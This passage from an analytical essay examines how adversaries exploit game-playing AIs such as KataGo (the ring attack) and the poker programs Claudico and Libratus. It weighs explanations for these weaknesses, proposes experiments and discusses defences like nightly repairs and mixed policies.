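If the exploits came only from unvisited positions, training on rings should eliminate them. Early results were encouraging. Wu reported that two months after he added ring positions to training, KataGo's evaluations of many of them had changed dramatically and were still improving. The original adversary's win rate against three KataGo network designs fell at about the same rate relative to the amount of training data. All three designs were convolutional, so convolutional networks can learn to evaluate at least many rings correctly.

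Retrained adversaries then found rings that still worked. The first adversary moved the ring from a corner to the middle of one side. Its win rate against the old, undefended KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so the old and new networks had overlapping but different weaknesses.

Tseng and colleagues' experiment, which trained attackers and defenders in turn, is stronger evidence of approximation error. The defenders regularly faced ring-building adversaries in training, so misjudging a ring was a frequent and damaging mistake. Even so, what they learned from one variant of the attack did not carry over smoothly to the next.

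A defender of the missing-experience explanation can reply that every new variant is another unvisited position. On this view, the nine rounds of training covered only a few of the many possible rings, and a large enough collection of attacks would leave no gaps, as Tseng and colleagues hope.

The reply is correct, but it does not rule out approximation error. Almost every position in the later stages of a Go game is new to the program, and KataGo usually judges new positions extremely well. The fact that a ring is unvisited therefore does not explain why the network generalises so much worse from one ring to another than it does elsewhere. A novice can learn to stop all the variants, so they have something in common that the network could learn.

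A participant in *there are probably no superhuman go ais strong human players* suggested how the problem might continue indefinitely. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them in one corner. The adversary would then move to another corner, and the network would learn about that one but forget the first. In Tseng and colleagues' experiments, the adversaries did keep changing their rings, but the defenders continued to beat adversaries from earlier rounds, so the weakness can persist without forgetting.

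### What the transformer test rules out

Before anyone had tried a transformer, Wu said he had no idea whether one would do better. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program still lost to the ring attack, and it misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards. A transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, so passing it that way cannot be necessary for the weakness to occur.

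This does not rule out a wrong rule of some other kind. The transformer's self-play games probably also contained few rings, so the test changed the network but did not fix the shortage of examples. A transformer might learn the correct rule more easily than a convolutional network given enough rings, and its failure with few examples is weak evidence against that.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. They suggest that a program whose only opponent has the same strength and reasoning may explore too little and get stuck in "local equilibria". This is plausible for rings, because if the network rates a ring as safe, the copy playing against it does too and is unlikely to spend dozens of moves surrounding it. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had a separate network, did pursue the attack. Its predictions during these games were less confident than KataGo's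 and changed more slowly. However, it had also trained on far more rings, so its success could come as much from that experience as from not being a copy of KataGo.

The ring attack most likely works because KataGo learned a rule that is nearly always right, and self-play produced too few exceptions to correct it. Missing experience alone is an unconvincing explanation, because KataGo has difficulty applying what it learns from one variant of the attack to the next. It is still unclear how much of that difficulty comes from the network's design and how much from the training opponent.

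### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep whole kinds of ring out of training. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) uses a similar test for simple tactics in Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to place five stones in a row. It keeps the results for new examples of familiar patterns separate from those for shapes that never appeared in training. The researchers treat rotations and reflections as the same before dividing the positions, so a mirror image of a training position cannot count as new. A separate program works out the correct moves from the rules, without using the code that shapes the training.

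Researchers could sort positions with rings by the ring's size, location and liberties, and by the stones inside it. They could then train a network on thousands of examples of some kinds and test it, without search, on new examples of those kinds and on the kinds they had left out. Errors on the kinds used in training would point to approximation error. If the network did well on those but badly on the others, it would have learned something narrower than the general rule.

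Repeating the test with convolutional and transformer networks trained on the same positions would show whether network design matters. Training on more kinds of attack would show whether wider coverage eventually leads a network to learn a general rule. If it did, the case for collecting more attacks would be much stronger.

Testing the effect of the training opponent requires another comparison. One network would train by ordinary self-play. A second, with the same design and number of games, would play some of its games against a separate attacker trained only to beat it. A third would play both sides itself, but start the same share of its games from positions the attacker had produced. If the second network learned to handle rings and the third did not, the different opponent would itself matter. If both learned equally well, the attacker's main contribution would be finding the positions.

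The original adversary could build winning rings on boards as small as 12 by 12, so researchers could run these comparisons without training a full-size program like KataGo several times.

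## Fixed programs against opponents who study them

A fixed policy keeps its weaknesses, whatever their cause, so an opponent can spend months looking for one and then use it in every game. An equilibrium strategy has no such weakness. Even if its owner published every probability in it, an opponent who studied it could not raise their average result above the game value.

This guarantee also holds over long matches, provided the program makes its random choices afresh in each game. Past games can teach an opponent the strategy, but not what the program will draw next. Over N games, an opponent can therefore expect to win at most

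N × (game value + exploitability).

An opponent using the best possible counter-strategy against Cepheus, the near-perfect limit poker program, would win about 79 big blinds on average over 80,000 hands. In 2015, four professionals won 7,327 big blinds from the no-limit program Claudico in a match of that length.

Practice can improve results against an equilibrium strategy too, but only up to the game value. A player who goes from losing heavily to losing slightly may just have stopped making mistakes. If a player's results stay above that value for long enough to rule out luck, the program is exploitable.

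### Claudico, 2015

Claudico was the successor to the program that won the 2014 computer poker competition. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015), one of its three developers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes Claudico's match against four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em: Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of them. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the specialists and dealt both members of each pair the same hands, with one holding the cards that Claudico held against the other.

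The professionals won an average of 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h), which was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. If the test was two-sided, 114,000 hands with the same average would have been enough to reach 95%.

The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), calls the professionals' lead a "statistical tie". This is misleading, because the lead narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is still fair evidence that the professionals were better. The announcement also lists the individual results, which range from a win of 529,033 chips for Li to a loss of 80,482 for Les. Li and his partner Kim accounted for 82% of the humans' lead.

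The professionals had seen Claudico's predecessor play before the match. Once it began, they looked for holes "all day long", as Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, says in *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015). Polk considered the biggest weakness to be the way Claudico translated unfamiliar bets. If an opponent bet a fraction x of the pot, and the nearest sizes in Claudico's abstraction were A and B, with A the smaller, the program treated the bet as A with probability

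(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. Suppose an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest options are a check (A = 0) and a bet of a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25). Claudico then treats the bet as a check one time in six.

These errors can build up over a hand. In one case, Claudico had put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was playing as if it had put in about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four, although it needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call and had about 33% against the opponent's actual hand. Ganzfried writes that such mistakes can add up to large losses against people who know about them and try to cause them.

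Accounts conflict on whether Claudico's frequent "limping" was another weakness. Limping means opening by matching the big blind instead of raising. In Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, Les explains that the professionals noticed Claudico limping with too many bad hands, which gave away information. Ganzfried, after talking to players who had analysed the hands, thought Claudico had made a profit overall when it limped.

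Claudico changed during the match, so the match is not a clean example of people learning to beat a fixed program. A supercomputer refined Claudico's strategy throughout the event, and its developers tried different software modules and removed some very large bets partway through. The professionals' lead grew more slowly in the second half, although they had studied Claudico for longer by then. The slower growth could reflect these changes or luck.

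Even the full margin was small compared with what a program with access to a bot's strategy could win. Local best response won 4,675 mBB/h from Hyperborean 2014, a bot of the same generation as Claudico. If Claudico was about as exploitable, four of the world's best players, after two weeks of work, won about 2% of what local best response could have won. Claudico may have been less exploitable, because it computed a more detailed strategy for the final betting round during play.

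### Libratus, 2017

Carnegie Mellon's next challenger, Libratus, played Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports a clear win for the program. The table compares the two matches from the professionals' side.

| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Length | Two weeks | 20 days |
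| Professionals' total | +732,713 chips | −1,766,250 chips |
| Professionals' average | +92 mBB/h | −147 mBB/h |
| Statistical significance | At 90%, not at 95% | P = 0.0002 if hands are independent |
| Prize money | $100,000 | $200,000 |

According to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), the university gave the professionals records of Libratus's hands, which they searched together every night of the match for a winning strategy. By the sixth day, they had cut Libratus's lead to less than 50,000 chips.

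Libratus then widened its lead. If the players completed the same number of hands each day, its average win rate rose from about 14 mBB/h over the first six days to about 204 over the remaining fourteen. The difference is a little over two standard errors, but day six stands out as a dividing point only in hindsight, so luck could explain much of the increase.

Kim gave another explanation in Aupperlee (2017), *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*. "We were literally one step behind Libratus every day," he said. Whenever the professionals arrived with a plan to exploit a weakness, either the weakness had never existed or the program had fixed it.

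### The overnight repairs

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually followed a strategy computed in advance and, like Claudico, rounded unfamiliar bets to a nearby size. From the third round on, it calculated a response to the exact bet. Opponents looking for weaknesses therefore had good reason to try unusual bet sizes in the first two rounds.

Each night, Libratus chose three of the bet sizes that the four professionals had used in the first betting round, favouring those that they had used often and that were far from any size in its abstraction. The supercomputer then worked out responses to them, and by morning Libratus could use any response that was close enough to a solution.

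In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm described this as patching the top three holes that the professionals had found and exploited. The published method adds bet sizes that opponents use often, whether or not those bets won money or exploited a weakness. Even so, *Libratus*, a shorter paper by Brown and Sandholm, explains that the additions gradually reduced the errors from rounding.

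The professionals therefore did not face a fixed strategy throughout the match. They played an average of 6,000 hands a day, or 1,500 each. Judging by the published significance level, the standard error of one day's average was about 177 mBB/h, so the professionals would have needed to win about 350 mBB/h for a day's result to be statistically significant. They could have found a weakness worth 300 mBB/h one day without it being clear from the score, and Libratus might have fixed it by the next morning.

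The result is good evidence that Libratus, running on a supercomputer and repaired nightly, could withstand 20 days of determined study by experts. It is weaker evidence of how Libratus would have done if its developers had frozen it on the first day, because the professionals never played a frozen version. Brown and Sandholm also acknowledge that both sides adapted, which is a reason not to take the calculated significance too literally.

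The main difference from Claudico may have been Libratus's ability to compute a new strategy after an opponent's exact bet, even one it had not seen before, rather than the repairs. In a small poker game where Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability exactly, a program that translated an unfamiliar bet into one it knew was exploitable for 1,465 mBB/h. Computing a new strategy with Libratus's method reduced this to 119 mBB/h.

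Claudico also computed new strategies late in the hand, but it used a method that *Search in Imperfect Information Games* calls unsafe. The method assumes that the opponent followed a particular strategy earlier in the hand, and an opponent can exploit this by playing differently. In one of Brown and Sandholm's small games, the unsafe method raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mBB/h, but it lowered exploitability in two others.

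### Why public play is a weak search

People can use a program for years without finding a large weakness in it. Anyone could download KataGo and practise against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either of their attacks on it between its 2019 release and 2022.

Most users had little reason to look for such an attack. Wang and colleagues note that people used KataGo as a practice partner and to analyse games, so they were mainly trying to learn good moves. The ring attack starts with moves that look bad and that KataGo rates as bad, so a student who trusts its analysis will learn to avoid them. Someone who tries them anyway will usually lose unless they know how to finish the attack.

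Prize money does not always reward players for searching for a program's weaknesses together. In the Claudico match, each professional received $10,000 plus a share of another $60,000, in proportion to their lead over the lowest-scoring human. By this formula, Li earned about $44,700 and Les $10,000. The total was the same whether the team won or lost, so a player who shared a weakness they had found could reduce their own pay. The Libratus match used a similar formula. The professionals studied together anyway, but a prize for beating the program as a team would have given them a better reason to do so.

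The number of games also matters, but only if players can build on earlier attempts. The adversary that learned the ring attack trained on about a million games. Someone who played five games a day would need almost 550 years to match that. The public could play a million games between them, but most players would start from scratch instead of continuing someone else's partly successful attack. Teams in OpenAI's Arena could repeat a winning plan, but AlphaStar played anonymously on the ladder, so its opponents could not.

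A private copy of the program makes its weaknesses much easier to find. An attacker can try different moves from the same position and see how the program replies, without revealing the plan or suffering losses from mistakes. The opponents of Claudico and Libratus had records of past hands, but they could not tell from these what the program would have done after a bet nobody made. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop an attack on a public program and use it against one that is not public.

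### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, had time and a strong incentive to study KataGo. He spent months preparing for a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026, according to The Korea Times. He received 150 million won for taking part and 50 million for each win. Starting each game with two handicap stones, Shin lost the first and won the next two.

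Korea JoongAng Daily puts the value of this start at roughly 18 points. The Korea Times puts it at 18.5 points and gives Black an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. If these estimates are roughly right, Black wins with perfect play, and a perfect player with White could lose every game to an equally good opponent.

The match therefore gives no useful lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, Black's best possible result and Black's result under perfect play are both 1. The difference is zero, so no number of wins by Shin would show that KataGo was exploitable in this version of the game. Measured by margin, Shin did worse than perfect play in both games he won. He won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo recovered about 14 and 7 points of its initial disadvantage. Shin may have given up some of those points deliberately, since a player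 who is ahead can do so to avoid risk.

The match tested whether KataGo could make up a large deficit against a strong player who makes mistakes, and whether Shin could protect his lead. Making up a deficit is a different skill from playing an equilibrium strategy, because when every move loses against perfect play, minimax theory gives no reason to prefer the move a person is most likely to answer badly. Shin said afterwards that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. Programs that assume strong replies may miss chances to set traps for weaker opponents.

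The match reports describe conventional play and don't mention the ring attack or any other known exploit. In the second game, KataGo began a complicated corner sequence, and Shin played more than 50 moves of it without an error. He later cut a large white group in two and won the resulting fight. In the third, he concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. In a ring attack, by contrast, KataGo usually seems to be winning until just before the capture. The attack can also overcome a far larger handicap. Kellin Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, used it to beat a KataGo bot that started with nine stones.

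Study probably helped Shin in more ordinary ways. Chosun Online reports that KataGo opened the third game with a move it had often played in his practice games. Before the match, Shin had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%. If he meant each game, his chance of winning at least two of three was under 3%, so he was probably too pessimistic. But three games are too few to show that he improved between the first and the last, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

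### Programs that keep learning or switch policies

Libratus's nightly repairs are one answer to opponents who study a program, but they do not recover chips already lost. If all four professionals had exploited a weakness worth 300 mBB/h for a full day, they would have won about 180,000 chips before the first repair, roughly a tenth of Libratus's final lead. Large weaknesses sometimes took more than one night to repair, according to Aupperlee, although Libratus used around 600 of the supercomputer's 846 nodes.

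Opponents can also manipulate a program that learns from them. A player might fold too often for a day, wait for the program to start bluffing more, and then call its bluffs. To reduce this risk, Brown and Sandholm used the professionals' bets mainly to decide which situations to study, then computed responses meant to work against any opponent. The professionals could still have wasted some of the nightly repairs by making unusual bets they did not plan to use again.

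This approach suits poker because the system can easily identify an unfamiliar bet and calculate a good response. In Go, KataGo's developers have no comparable way to calculate the right answer to every ring, and new variations of the attack kept working after they trained the program on the known ones. Developers also have to retest each new version in case a repair has made its ordinary play worse.

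Another option is to train several policies and secretly choose one at random before each game. The mixture is never more exploitable than the weighted average of its policies' exploitability, because no single plan can do better against a policy than that policy's best response. Suppose trick A always beats the first of two Go policies and always loses to the second, while trick B does the reverse. An opponent who must commit to one trick will win only half the games against an even mixture, although either policy alone would lose every game to the trick that beats it.

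Mixing helps much less if the policies share a weakness. Ring attacks have beaten several separately trained Go programs, so choosing among them would not remove the problem. In a long game, an opponent may also recognise the policy from its early moves and choose a trick that works against it. Libratus varied its play in a more limited way. Once it began computing a new strategy during a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%. The professionals therefore had to keep adapting to new sizes, but this would not have protected Libratus from a plan that worked whatever the bet sizes.

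Training several policies takes more computation than training one, and adding weaker policies lowers the program's average strength. If one policy wins 60% of its ordinary games and another wins 50%, an even mixture wins 55%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with populations of agents, as in AlphaStar's league, may make programs more robust but would require more computation. Mixing also makes weaknesses harder for testers to find. With ten equally likely policies, a tester meets each one in only a tenth of the games, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than it is with a single policy.
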